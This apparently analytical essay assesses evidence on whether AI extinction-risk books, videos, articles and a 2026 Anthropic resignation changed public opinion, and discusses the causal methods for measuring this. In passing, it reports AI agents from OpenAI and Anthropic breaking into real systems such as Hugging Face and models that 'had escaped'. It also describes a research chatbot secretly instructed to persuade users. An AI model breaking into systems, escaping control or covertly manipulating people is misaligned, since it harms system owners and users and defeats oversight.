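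AI researchers are harder to persuade, or at least harder to study. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with professional or postgraduate experience of AI. They rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after a short reading. Field randomly assigned each person a summary of the danger by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of two other warnings about technology, or a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. People became slightly more concerned on average, but the change could have been due to chance, and Field found no clear difference between the readings.

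Field suggests that experts have coherent views of AI that a short text can't easily shift. That may be true, but the survey was too small to test it. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups that small, a comparison of final answers has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.85 standard deviations or more (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread). Hardly any short message has an effect that large.

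#### Comparing messages with one another

Campaigners often want to know which of several messages to use, but the methods they choose don't measure persuasion. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on six themes and found extinction the weakest. They had no control group that saw no messages, so even the strongest theme might not have changed anyone's view.

Dial tests, in which members of a focus group turn a dial up or down to show how much they like what they hear, have the same limitation. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) reports on tests run in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. It recommends a story that starts with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moves on to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and ends with future catastrophes. According to Engagious,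 this worked for both sexes and both political camps. Trippenbach and colleagues favour a similar order, except that theirs doesn't end with catastrophe. But people can like a speech without changing their opinions, and nobody compared these listeners with people who had heard a different speech or none.

### Paid attention and ordinary life

In all these studies, the researchers made sure people saw the message, usually by paying them, and asked for their views straight afterwards. A recent experiment on a different subject suggests how much these conditions matter.

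Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for three months. During the last eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion of a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Everyone else had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of these people had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds on the same issue.

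That one open conversation shifted opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times the 0.034 shift from eight weeks of occasional, hidden persuasion. If the policy had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have moved about 21% of votes in the intended direction and the hidden persuasion about 1%, though chance alone could explain the 1%. Velez and colleagues compare the smaller effect to the effect campaign advertisements have on how much voters like a candidate.

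A small part of the difference arose because many people never received the message. The chatbot mentioned a basic income to only 60% of the people it was supposed to persuade, and the share would have been far lower if the researchers hadn't changed the software after five weeks to encourage talk about the economy. If the mentions affected only the people who saw them, the effect on those people was about 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or 0.06 standard deviations, which is only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The rest of the gap must come from other differences. A passing remark is weaker than a whole conversation about one subject, and the people who had the open conversation answered the questions as soon as it ended.

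Someone who scrolls past a clip about AI extinction, or hears Soares for five minutes on a podcast about something else, is much like the people who got passing remarks. Viewers and readers in the AI risk experiments were closer to those who had the open conversation, so those experiments give a rough upper limit on what the same texts would do in a news feed. The limit doesn't apply to people who choose to read a whole book, because they give the argument far more attention than anyone in these experiments did.

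### How quickly a change fades

None of these researchers followed up weeks later on the views of people who had seen AI-risk messages. The Observatory assumed, from earlier research on other subjects, that about half the effect would last.

In a smaller test, Velez and colleagues did survey people again. During the first month, they told everyone to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave half of them a favourable account and the other half a balanced one. Because everyone discussed the same subject, demand effects are less of a worry. The favourable account shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later, so about 60% of the effect remained. Both figures have margins of error of 0.07 to 0.08, so the true loss might be much larger or close to nothing.

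If an effect kept fading at that speed, it would halve about every four weeks, and only about 1% of the book's first-week effect on opinion would have been left when YouGov asked about extinction again in April 2026. Fading tends to slow down, though, and people who have become interested in a subject come across it again. An advocate could reasonably hope that readers would notice later news about AI accidents and remember the argument. But a campaign that counts how many people have changed their minds by the end of a video is counting when the number is highest.

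### Video and text

Since 2025, advocates have put a lot of money into video, partly because they believe it is more persuasive than print. In the Observatory's first test, videos raised people's estimates of extinction risk nearly 5 points more than articles did. But the videos and articles had different content, so the medium may not have been the reason.

A fair comparison of video and text uses the same words in both. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues did this in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, first with 48 political advertisements and then with 24 popular YouTube clips about Covid-19. In the two experiments, 7,609 Americans either watched a video, read a transcript of it or saw nothing. According to MIT News' *Is watching believing?*, people were modestly more likely to believe that something had happened if they had seen it on video. Video's advantage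 in changing their attitudes and behaviour was only a third as large.

MIT News also reports that the difference between watching and reading was as great as the difference between reading and seeing nothing. If so, the videos had about twice the effect of the transcripts, though Wittenberg and colleagues describe the extra effect on attitudes as small. One of them, David Rand, pointed out that video might also attract people's attention where text wouldn't. The experiment couldn't measure this because the researchers decided who watched and who read. Attracting attention is probably the main benefit of video for a channel like AI in Context, since few of the millions of people who clicked on its first video would have read a transcript. But they watched only 29% of the video on average, so it can't have had its full effect on them.

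### Whether a whole book does more

Yudkowsky and Soares could say that none of this tests their method, because a book can answer each objection in turn, while a headline or a three-minute text has no room to. The first round of the AI Impacts survey suggests that objections matter a great deal, since people who saw unanswered counterarguments mostly became less worried.

Researchers very rarely test how reading a whole book changes people's views, because it is hard to get people to read one. The University of Pennsylvania unintentionally made such a test possible in the summer of 2007. It sent all its new students Michael Pollan's *The Omnivore's Dilemma*, a 464-page bestseller about the American food industry, and asked them to read it before they arrived. Hormes, Rozin and colleagues (2013), in *Reading a book can change your mind*, surveyed an introductory psychology class that autumn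 and compared the first-year students with older ones, who had not been sent the book. A year later they surveyed the next class, in which the second-year students had been asked to read it. The table shows how much more the students assigned the book agreed with some of its themes, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Attitude | Gap in 2007 | Gap a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all seven questions | 1.1 | 0.1 |
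| The quality of American food is declining | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Opposed to subsidies that promote eating corn | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Inclined to buy organic food | 1.3 | −0.1 |
| Reluctant to eat meat | 0.9 | −0.2 |

The first gap in the top row is about 0.55 standard deviations, 1.5 times the effect of the open conversation about a basic income. That is large, given that only 54% of the new students said they had read all or most of the book. A year later the gap had almost disappeared, and only the beliefs about food quality and subsidies were still measurably different.

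Hormes and colleagues suggest that these beliefs lasted because they were new to the students and didn't require them to change what they ate. That is fairly good news for Yudkowsky and Soares, because most people have never thought much about whether a superintelligence would kill everyone and can come to believe it without changing any habit. But the result also fits the view that extinction warnings win people's agreement without getting them to act, since the attitudes that faded in Pennsylvania were the ones closest to action.

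The study has weaknesses. The university chose who got the book by year of entry, not at random, and first-year students may differ from older ones in other ways. Comparing them with the next year's new students, who are closer in age but never received the book, gives a smaller gap of about 0.8 points. The published statistics imply that only about 310 of the 594 students in the 2007 survey answered the questions about food. The university also organised a lecture and discussion groups, so the book wasn't the only influence. Students may have felt they were supposed to agree with a book the university had chosen, though Hormes and colleagues doubt this, because students were willing to admit they hadn't finished it and their ratings of its quality varied widely.

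The extra effect also takes much more time. Reading 464 pages takes most people more than ten hours, while the open conversation about a basic income fitted into a survey. If a book has one and a half times the effect of a short conversation, its effect per hour is far smaller. Advocates who can get only a limited amount of the public's time might do better with many short messages, unless the book's effect lasts longer. Nobody has compared the two directly.

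A direct test of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would be affordable. Researchers could post it to people chosen at random, post an unrelated book to a control group, and ask both groups about AI six months later in a survey that didn't mention either book. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations, they would need about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

people in each group. Suppose the book shifts those who read it by 0.2 standard deviations, and half of the people who receive it do so. The average effect is then 0.1, and each group needs about 1,570 people. At $30 each, copies for the first group would cost about $47,000, less than a third of what 80,000 Hours spent on its first video.

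## What would have happened without the campaign

An experiment that mails a book to randomly chosen people could measure the book's effect on them, but not the effect of the interviews, reviews and arguments that make up the rest of a campaign. To estimate the combined effect, researchers need a substitute for the counterfactual, which is the same country without the campaign. Studies of films, a reality show and news stories have used several substitutes, and each depends on an assumption that can fail.

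### Before and after a single broadcast

The easiest substitute is the same population just before the campaign. Anyone who makes this comparison assumes that nothing else changed in the meantime, which is most believable when little time has passed.

*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, allowed a comparison within a single evening. ABC broadcast it on 20 November to tens of millions more people than expected. According to *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’ Expectations and Receptions of The Day After* (Overpeck, 2012), campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons organised viewing parties because they thought the film would win people over, and conservatives attacked it for fear that it would.

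For *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) telephoned random national samples on the evening the film aired, 510 people before it and 418 after. They concluded that the film had not transformed views of nuclear weapons or nuclear war. The one surprise was a swing that helped President Reagan, whose weapons policy the freeze campaigners opposed.

With samples of that size, the margin of error on a change near 50% is about 6.5 points. The researchers could easily have missed a real shift of four points, or about 7 million adults at the time. They also couldn't separate the film's effect from that of the official response. As soon as the film ended, ABC interviewed Secretary of State George Shultz, who said that preventing nuclear war had been American policy for decades. Some of the people who moved towards Reagan may have been reacting to Shultz.

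By then the film had been in the news for weeks, so even the people interviewed beforehand had probably heard about it. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, started two weeks earlier and questioned the same people again after the broadcast. They found substantial changes. Respondents thought more about nuclear war and were less confident that they could survive one or help prevent it, but they were more likely to say they would take part in anti-nuclear activities.

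Many of these changes also appeared among people who hadn't watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak think the public controversy affected everyone. If so, comparing viewers with non-viewers would understate the film's effect. But over a longer interval, other events could also have contributed to the changes. Three days after the broadcast, for example, Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on missiles in Europe, which could have frightened viewers and non-viewers alike.

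The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because they emphasised different questions. A film can make people more afraid of nuclear war without changing which weapons policy they support.

### Extending the earlier trend

Fear of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and was already falling when the film came out, according to a University of Chicago master's thesis by Powell. Anyone comparing polls taken months apart would have to allow for that decline. An *interrupted time series* does so by fitting a line to many measurements:

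y(t) = a + b × t + c × A(t).

Here *t* counts the months, *b* is the existing trend, A(t) is 0 before the campaign and 1 afterwards, and *c* is the effect, measured as the size of the jump. Suppose 40%, 39%, 38% and 37% of people were afraid in the four months before a film, and 37% in the month after it. A before-and-after comparison shows no change, but the existing trend would have given 36%, so the estimated effect is one point.

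Estimating what would have happened without the campaign means assuming that the earlier trend would have continued, and with few polls the estimate can vary widely depending on which ones are used. YouGov asked its question about AI extinction six times before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. A straight line through all six results predicts that 36% would be concerned in April 2026. The actual figure was 45%, so the book would seem to have raised concern by nine percentage points. A line through only the last three results, when concern was rising, predicts 52%, which would suggest that the book lowered concern by seven points.

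### Comparing changes in different places

A second series from somewhere the campaign didn't reach can show what the trend would have done. In *difference-in-differences*, researchers subtract the change in the untreated place from the change in the treated one:

effect = (T₁ − T₀) − (C₁ − C₀),

where T is the place with the campaign, C is the comparison, and 0 and 1 mean before and after. If concern rises from 42% to 50% in cities on a book tour and from 30% to 35% elsewhere, the estimate is (50 − 42) − (35 − 30) = 3 points.

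The places may start at different levels, but the comparison assumes that without the campaign they would have changed by the same amount. Economists call this *parallel trends*. Kahn-Lang and Lang (2019) point out in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Differences-in-Differences* that "the same amount" can mean several things. Suppose the share of people saying yes rises from 80% to 82% in the comparison group and starts at 50% in the treated group. If both groups would have gained two points, the treated group should reach 52%. But the comparison group's gain also means that a tenth of those who had been saying no changed their answer. If the same fraction changed in the treated group, it would reach 55%. Two standard statistical models give about 53%.

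If the treated group ends at 54%, the campaign's estimated effect is +2, +1 or −1 points, depending on that choice. Kahn-Lang and Lang therefore want researchers to explain why the groups started at different levels, and why the same cause wouldn't also make them change at different speeds.

#### *An Inconvenient Truth*

*The Al Gore Effect* (Jacobsen, 2011) applied the method to the 2006 documentary in which Al Gore warns about climate change. Cinemas in 1,389 American zip codes showed the film. Jacobsen compared purchases of carbon offsets, which are voluntary payments to projects that reduce emissions, in zip codes within 10 miles of one of these and in zip codes further away. The data covered 12,902 purchases from the non-profit Carbonfund.

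Jacobsen chose offsets because the film's effect on most other behaviour would have been too small to detect. If 2% of residents saw the film and each used 10% less electricity, a zip code's consumption would fall by only 0.2%. Offset purchases were rare and depended mainly on concern about the climate, so a few new buyers could increase them by a large percentage.

In the two months after the release, purchases rose about 50% more in the nearby zip codes than in the distant ones. That was roughly 182 extra offsets, worth about $16,000. Purchases in the two groups had followed similar trends before the film and did so again after it left cinemas. The estimated effect also tended to be larger closer to a cinema, as one would expect if the film caused the increase.

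The effect was weaker and uncertain in the third and fourth months, and close to zero by October. Each offset typically covered one year, so buyers who were still convinced should have returned in June and July 2007, but Jacobsen found no second rise. Carbonfund sent no specific reminder that the year was up, so some buyers may have forgotten.

The film played more in liberal areas, so other climate news that summer could have affected people near a screening differently from people farther away. When Jacobsen let the change vary with the characteristics of local residents, the estimate fell only to about 40%. If anything, the effect was larger in conservative areas, though this could have been chance. People far from a screening could still read about Gore in the newspapers, so the comparison measures what a nearby screening added to the national campaign and leaves out any effect of publicity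 that reached everyone equally.

Someone could repeat the study with *The AI Doc* and count letters to Congress or donations by zip code. The effect would be harder to find because *The AI Doc* earned $1.3 million in its first two weeks and its earnings were already falling, while *An Inconvenient Truth* earned about $20 million in its first two months.

### The dispute over *16 and Pregnant*

In June 2009, MTV began showing *16 and Pregnant*, a reality series that follows teenagers through late pregnancy and early motherhood. It came out nationwide on a single day, as a book does. In *Media Influences on Social Outcomes*, Kearney and Levine (2014) estimated that the series reduced teenage births by 4.3% over the following 18 months, which would be 24% of the national decline. Newspapers first reported a higher figure. *Teen Mom Study*, a Wellesley College page publicising the research, gives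 5.7%, or about a third of the decline.

#### How they estimated it

Because the show was available everywhere, the two economists compared television markets where many teenagers were likely to watch with markets where few were. They predicted its audience from MTV's ratings in the year before it began, rather than using the show's own ratings, because teenagers might watch it most in places where attitudes to pregnancy were already changing. This makes the earlier ratings an *instrumental variable*, something that affects how many people see the show but has no other connection with changes in the birth rate.

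They followed 205 markets through the 24 quarters from 2005 to 2010. For each extra ratings point MTV had before the show, the show itself later gained about 1.5 points, and the teenage birth rate fell about 3.6% relative to other markets. Dividing one by the other gives the effect of a ratings point for the show:

−3.6% ÷ 1.5 ≈ −2.4%.

#### The challenge

Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner (2018), in *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions*, argued that birth rates in these markets were not on parallel trends. The female population was 7.6% black in the quarter of markets that watched MTV least and 20.3% black in the quarter that watched it most. From 2005 to 2010, births fell by 1.9% a year among white teenagers, 2.9% among black teenagers and 6.3% among Hispanic teenagers. The recession that began shortly before the show may have widened these differences. Teenage births might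 therefore have fallen faster in markets that watched a lot of MTV even without the show.

When Jaeger and colleagues let trends vary with each market's 2005 racial make-up and unemployment rate, the estimated effect shrank to about a tenth of its original size and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

Jaeger and colleagues also ran *placebo tests*, in which researchers pretend that the campaign began on an earlier date. A sound method should find no effect. Using only data from before the show, they tried 11 false starting dates, and in their simplest comparison nine of them produced a statistically significant fall in births. These results are weaker evidence against the method than they appear, because the tests overlapped and used much of the same data. After the strictest correction for multiple tests, none of the 11 was significant.

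#### The reply

In *A Comment on Jaeger, Joyce, and Kaestner (2018)*, Kearney and Levine stood by their estimate. They pointed out that trends among white teenagers did look parallel, and that white teenagers accounted for much of the effect. They thought their critics had added so many controls closely related to MTV viewing that little variation was left to detect any effect. Their critics had also asked why the effect was clear only among white teenagers, when black and Hispanic teenagers watched at least as much. Kearney and Levine replied that average viewing doesn't show how many people were open to influence, and that their estimate for Hispanic teenagers was larger but less precise.

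Kearney and Levine conceded in an earlier reply, *Does Reality TV Induce Real Effects?* (2016), that trends weren't parallel in the mid-2000s. But births in markets that watched a lot of MTV fell below their earlier trend when the show began, while at the false dates that trend continued.

Kearney and Levine also ran a placebo test, using a false start date in early 2008. It gave a fall of 1.3%, compared with 3.6% for the real date. The 1.3% was not significant, but its margin of error was about 3.3 points, so the test can't rule out a false effect as large as the real one. Kahn-Lang and Lang warn that failing to find different trends doesn't show that the trends were parallel. Even trends that were parallel before a campaign might have separated later without it.

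They also disagreed about the evidence for how the show worked. Kearney and Levine had linked the show to more searches and tweets about birth control, and cited many tweets from viewers who said it made them want to use birth control. Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner found in *Tweet Sixteen and Pregnant* that the link disappeared or reversed once they included weeks without new episodes.

The show may have reduced births, but the claim that it caused a quarter of the national decline needs stronger evidence than this. The same method would be even riskier for a book about AI. A researcher might compare cities that bought a lot of serious nonfiction before September 2025 with cities that bought little. The cities that bought a lot probably have more liberal residents, and concern about extinction has risen among liberals but not among conservatives, so worry could easily have grown more in those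 cities even without the book.

### Building a comparison from several places

Sometimes no single place resembles the one with the campaign. The *synthetic control* method combines several, choosing weights so that their average matches the treated place for years beforehand:

Ŷ(t) = w₁Y₁(t) + w₂Y₂(t) + … + wₙYₙ(t),

where each Y is an untreated place and the weights are positive and add up to 1. After the campaign begins, the gap between the real place and the weighted average is the estimated effect.

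Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller estimated the effect of California's 1988 tobacco programme, which raised cigarette taxes and paid for anti-smoking advertising. They compared California with a weighted average of other states, mostly Utah, Nevada, Montana and Colorado. By 2000, annual cigarette sales were about 26 packs per person lower in California than in the weighted average. The estimate covers the whole programme, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the advertising.

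Researchers who use this method assume that the weighted average would have kept matching the treated place without the campaign. They need comparison places that the campaign didn't affect, and a long run of earlier data to make the assumption believable. Hardly any state or country has polls that repeat the same question about extinction from AI often enough to provide a match.

### Surveys interrupted by an event

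If something unexpected happens while a survey is under way, researchers can compare people interviewed just before the event with people interviewed just after. Both groups answer the same questions by the same method, and nobody chose their interview date with the event in mind.

The comparison is fair only if the two groups are otherwise alike, and pollsters often reach some kinds of people sooner than others. Suppose 30% of retired people and 50% of everyone else worry about AI. If retired people make up 40% of the early interviews and 20% of the later ones, concern will appear to rise from 42% to 46% even though nobody has changed their mind. Researchers can weight the two groups to match on age, but not on traits they didn't record.

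The event also has to be a surprise. A resignation can qualify, as Jacob Coxon's might, but a book whose publisher announced the date months ahead can't, because people who follow the subject may already have reacted. Reviews and interviews also spread a book's publicity over several weeks. Even when the event is a surprise, the comparison shows only its effect in the first few days.

### Letting chance decide the date

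King, Schneer and White (2017) avoided most of these problems in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* by persuading competing news outlets to publish some of their articles at randomly chosen times. The negotiations took nearly five years.

In each experiment, two to five mostly small outlets prepared articles on one topic within a broad policy area, such as immigration or climate. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, and chose one at random. The outlets published the articles in that week and carried on as usual in the other. Articles published online for one group of people soon reach others, a common difficulty that the researchers avoided by treating the whole country as the experimental subject in each week.

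Across 35 pairs of weeks between October 2014 and March 2016, publishing the articles increased the number of Twitter posts about the broad policy area by 19% on the first day. The effect was gone by about the sixth day. In total, the articles produced 13,166 extra posts, equal to 63% of one ordinary day's discussion or about 10% of the week's. The number of people posting rose too, by 24% on the first day, so the extra posts didn't just come from the same people writing more.

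The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points in the direction the articles favoured. King and colleagues cautioned that the articles may have changed people's minds or merely encouraged people who already agreed to speak up. We would expect the same pattern after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* if the book helped people voice fears they already had.

The design suits only articles that can wait a week, so it doesn't cover breaking news, and the researchers usually chose quiet weeks. When the comparison week came second, any effect that lasted longer than a week would continue into it and make the estimate too low. The effect on Twitter faded quickly, which suggests that this was a small problem there, but it could be a serious one for beliefs that change more slowly.

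Few researchers can run an experiment like this, so most look for events that happen to resemble one. In slides about the experiment, King (2018) mentions a new television tower whose signal doesn't reach people behind a hill, and the arrival of Fox News in some towns but not others.

### Why a book launch is so hard to study

Jaeger and colleagues concluded from studying the TV show *16 and Pregnant* that anything introduced everywhere at once is difficult to evaluate, because there is no obvious comparison and anything else that affects the whole country at the same time can distort the result. All of this applies to Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

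| Design | What it needs | What happened in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | A "before" without the campaign, and no other news | MIRI had been promoting the book since May, and AI was constantly in the news |
| Interrupted time series | Many polls on both sides of the launch | YouGov had asked its question six times in over two years, and next asked it in April 2026 |
| Difference-in-differences | Similar places without the book | Shops, podcasts and reviews reached the whole country |
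| Synthetic control | Several places without the book, with long records | The book was on sale abroad too, and its authors' interviews were online everywhere |
| Interrupted survey | An unexpected event | The publisher had announced the date |
| Randomisation | A lottery that decides who gets the message, or when | Anyone could buy the book on the same day |

### What a publisher or campaign could randomise

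No AI-risk campaign appears to have published a study that randomised its release, tour or advertising. Researchers including Hoes and Gilardi have randomly assigned messages about extinction, but to paid participants. A campaign can still randomise much of what it does around a national launch, even though it can't undo the launch itself.

#### Cities

An author who plans to visit 40 cities could randomly choose 20 to visit in the autumn and leave the rest for the spring. Surveying all 40 between the two halves of the tour, and comparing the cities already visited with the others, would show the tour's effect. Every city would still get a visit. The same approach works for billboards and local radio.

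Randomising by city takes many more interviews than randomising by person, because people in the same city share newspapers, employers and politics. Researchers have to multiply the size of a simple random sample by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of interviews in each city and *ρ* (rho) measures how alike people in the same city are. Suppose 45% of people are concerned about extinction and local advertising raises this by 3 points. A simple random sample would need about 4,300 people in each group. With 100 interviews in each city and ρ at 0.01, the multiplier is 1.99, so each group needs about 8,600 people in 86 cities. That makes 172 cities altogether, most of the 205 television markets in the *16 and Pregnant* study.

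A three-point rise across a whole city is also optimistic. If only a third of residents notice the advertising, the rise among them would have to average nine points. Surveying each city beforehand would reduce the sample needed. Instead of interviewing residents, a campaign could also count searches, sales or letters to representatives in each city, which cost much less to collect.

In November 2026, MIRI planned outdoor advertisements in New York for its new campaign. Advertising in a single city chosen for its importance makes the campaign's effect hard to measure, because anything else that happens there in the same weeks could explain a change. Advertising in ten medium-sized cities drawn from a list of twenty would have been more informative, though it would have reached fewer journalists.

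#### Online advertisements

A campaign can withhold its online advertisements from a random tenth of the people who would otherwise see them. That tenth serves as a control group, because it differs from the rest of the audience only by chance. Google and Meta offer advertisers tests of this kind, with a short survey for both groups.

One advertisement probably has a tiny effect on opinion. Detecting a one-point change in an opinion that about half of people hold takes around 39,000 answers from people who saw the advertisement and as many from people who didn't. A campaign could more easily measure whether people search for the book or watch a longer video. People who didn't see the advertisement may still hear about it from friends who did, which makes the estimated effect too small.

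#### Copies of the book

If researchers mail the book to randomly chosen people and half of them read it, the test needs about 1,570 completed surveys in each group. The researchers have to start with about 2,240 people in each group if 30% don't answer six months later.

They would need fewer people if they first asked who would accept a free book and drew lots only among those who said yes. If 80% of those who receive the book read it, the average effect rises from 0.1 to 0.16 standard deviations. Each group would then need about 610 completed surveys, which means starting with roughly 880 people per group. The result would apply only to people willing to accept such a book, but they are more like its potential buyers than the general public is. Those who lose the draw could receive their copy after the final survey.

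The analysis has to include everyone in the draw, whether or not they opened the book. Comparing only the readers with the control group would bring back the original problem, because people who finish a book about extinction probably differ from those who don't. To find the effect on readers, researchers can divide the average effect by the share who read the book, which gives 0.16 ÷ 0.8 = 0.2. Kearney and Levine did a similar calculation, but they relied on the disputed ratings, whereas this design uses a lottery.

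#### Articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory, which places articles in newspapers, could copy the experiment by King and colleagues most directly. It would need to prepare each article in advance, agree on two possible weeks with the editor, and toss a coin to choose between them. A video channel could do the same with its release dates. Searches and Wikipedia page views would provide the outcome data at almost no cost.

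One pair of weeks would not be enough to show an effect, because attention has a 50% chance of being higher in the chosen week even if the article does nothing. With five pairs, the chance that attention is higher in the chosen week every time falls to (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. Measuring the size of the effect takes more pairs, and King and colleagues needed 35. A campaign publishing one article a month would need almost three years to reach that number, but several groups sharing their results could reach it in one year.

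## A test case: the Anthropic resignation of September 2026

Nobody can randomize when an AI researcher resigns, but a surprise resignation separates before from after more sharply than a book launch does. Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 is the best case so far, because his warning spread much further than similar ones and several pollsters asked about AI and human survival that month.

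### The post and the response

Coxon had helped train models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years. He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology could kill everyone before 2030, and that senior staff admit this fear privately but play it down to the press. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), two colleagues still at Anthropic backed him that night. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on keeping AI systems to the goals people intend, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that senior employees were generally the most worried.

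Coxon began a round of interviews the same day. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously. Forlini covers AI, and this was the first time a warning like this had come up in her group chat with reporters who don't cover it. An arts reporter asked her what to do about the "impending AI apocalypse".

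Coxon had no good answer to that question, and several journalists criticised him for it. Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" without evidence of specific negligence. Forlini pointed out that he proposed no law and that his main appeal was to other AI researchers. He had hardly asked ordinary people to do anything, which limits what we can learn from SmarterArticles' finding that their behaviour hadn't changed afterwards.

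Politicians responded within about two days, according to Lichtenberg. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development. A week later, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quoted the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were rules. President Trump continued to dismiss such warnings.

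### A hundred times the views

| Warning | Reported views on X | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike leaves OpenAI, May 2024 | 6.1 million | Little organised opposition to data centres; much of the public saw a quarrel inside one company |
| Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic, February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours | Opinion on data centres just turning hostile |
| Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic, September 2026 | Over 115 million after a day, over 150 million after two | Most people against local data centres; AI agents had broken into real computer systems that summer |

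Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, wrote that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Fortune (2026) printed the same figure. The figure was for views, and X can count one person several times. This matters less when comparing posts, because X presumably overcounted all three. The fairest comparison is with Sharma, since both figures cover roughly the first two days, and Coxon had about 150 times as many views.

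The counts also suggest that the surge slowed quickly. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reported 115 million views on 9 September, and Forlini reported 150 million the following afternoon. The second day therefore added roughly 35 million views, less than a third as many as the first.

### Why this warning spread

#### Support from colleagues

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found Hubinger's reply more shocking than the resignation. Former employees had made such claims before, but here a senior employee publicly agreed that his employer's product might kill everyone. Coxon also had less to gain than most insiders. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Axios that he no longer benefited from "juicing up" the company's value.

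An earlier warning had far more support from colleagues than Coxon's did. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. By Lichtenberg's account, politicians of both parties did not respond to the letter as they later did to Coxon. So public agreement among insiders can't be enough by itself to get that response.

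#### Data centres

In three separate polling series, American opinion on data centres shifted from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September, Gallup and YouGov both found at least 71% against one being built locally, making data centres less popular than nuclear power stations. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 77% worried about higher electricity prices. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction.

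This anger may have helped the post spread, so it confounds any claim that Coxon's words alone caused the response. But worrying about an electricity bill is very different from expecting extinction, and Sharma's post doesn't fit the explanation very well, because it drew fewer views than Leike's even though hostility to the industry was greater by then.

#### The summer's accidents

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by their models about a week apart, and both companies paused some of their evaluations. Forlini thinks the break-in at Hugging Face gave people a tangible example of AI going rogue. Before that, Leike and Sharma had to ask readers to imagine one.

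The July letter came after OpenAI's models had escaped, when data centres were already unpopular, and it had the support of colleagues, but it provoked a weaker response. That leaves the differences between a letter and a resignation to explain the gap. Coxon was one person giving up a job, and he wrote that AI might kill us all, while the letter asked for better tools.

Blunt language might also help explain the gap between Coxon and the others who resigned. Leike's best-known line was that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril". Neither line is as plain as Coxon's claim about everyone dying within a few years. Soares would expect the plainest version to do best. But four warnings are too few to separate the effect of bluntness from other differences, including luck.

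### How luck could produce the gap

Lichtenberg describes two kinds of cascade that can make one message spread enormously while a similar one doesn't.

An *availability cascade*, in which repetition makes a claim seem plausible, can start with a single event. Someone who sees five posts about AI extinction in a day may become more worried even if all five are about the same resignation.

In an *information cascade*, people copy one another for sensible reasons. Suppose users of X see a warning one after another. Each user sees what earlier users did and has a private hunch about whether the warning is credible, which is right two times in three. The first two have favourable hunches and share the post. The third has an unfavourable hunch, but two hunches outweigh one, so he shares it too. Everyone after him faces the same choice and does the same. A million people might share the post, but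 their shares would carry no more information than the first two hunches. If the warning isn't credible, there is a one in nine chance (1/3 × 1/3) that the first two people both get it wrong and start the cascade.

Sharing can also turn a small difference in appeal into a huge difference in reach. Suppose 100,000 people see a post at first, and each view leads on average to *R* more. The total number of views is

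100,000 × (1 + R + R² + …) = 100,000 ÷ (1 − R).

If *R* is 0.9, the post gets 1 million views, like Sharma's. If *R* is 0.984, it gets about 6 million, like Leike's. If *R* is 0.999, it gets 100 million. On these assumptions, Coxon's post needed only 11% more sharing per view than Sharma's to get a hundred times as many views. A share from one famous account or a quiet news day could make that much difference. The view counts are therefore very poor evidence of how much more convincing people found Coxon.

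Both kinds of cascade are compatible with the other explanations, because a cascade starts more easily in an audience that already distrusts AI companies. Lichtenberg adds that a cascade can make agreement look far more widespread than it is, so it helps to look at polls as well as posts.

### Why 53%, 63% and 73% are not a trend

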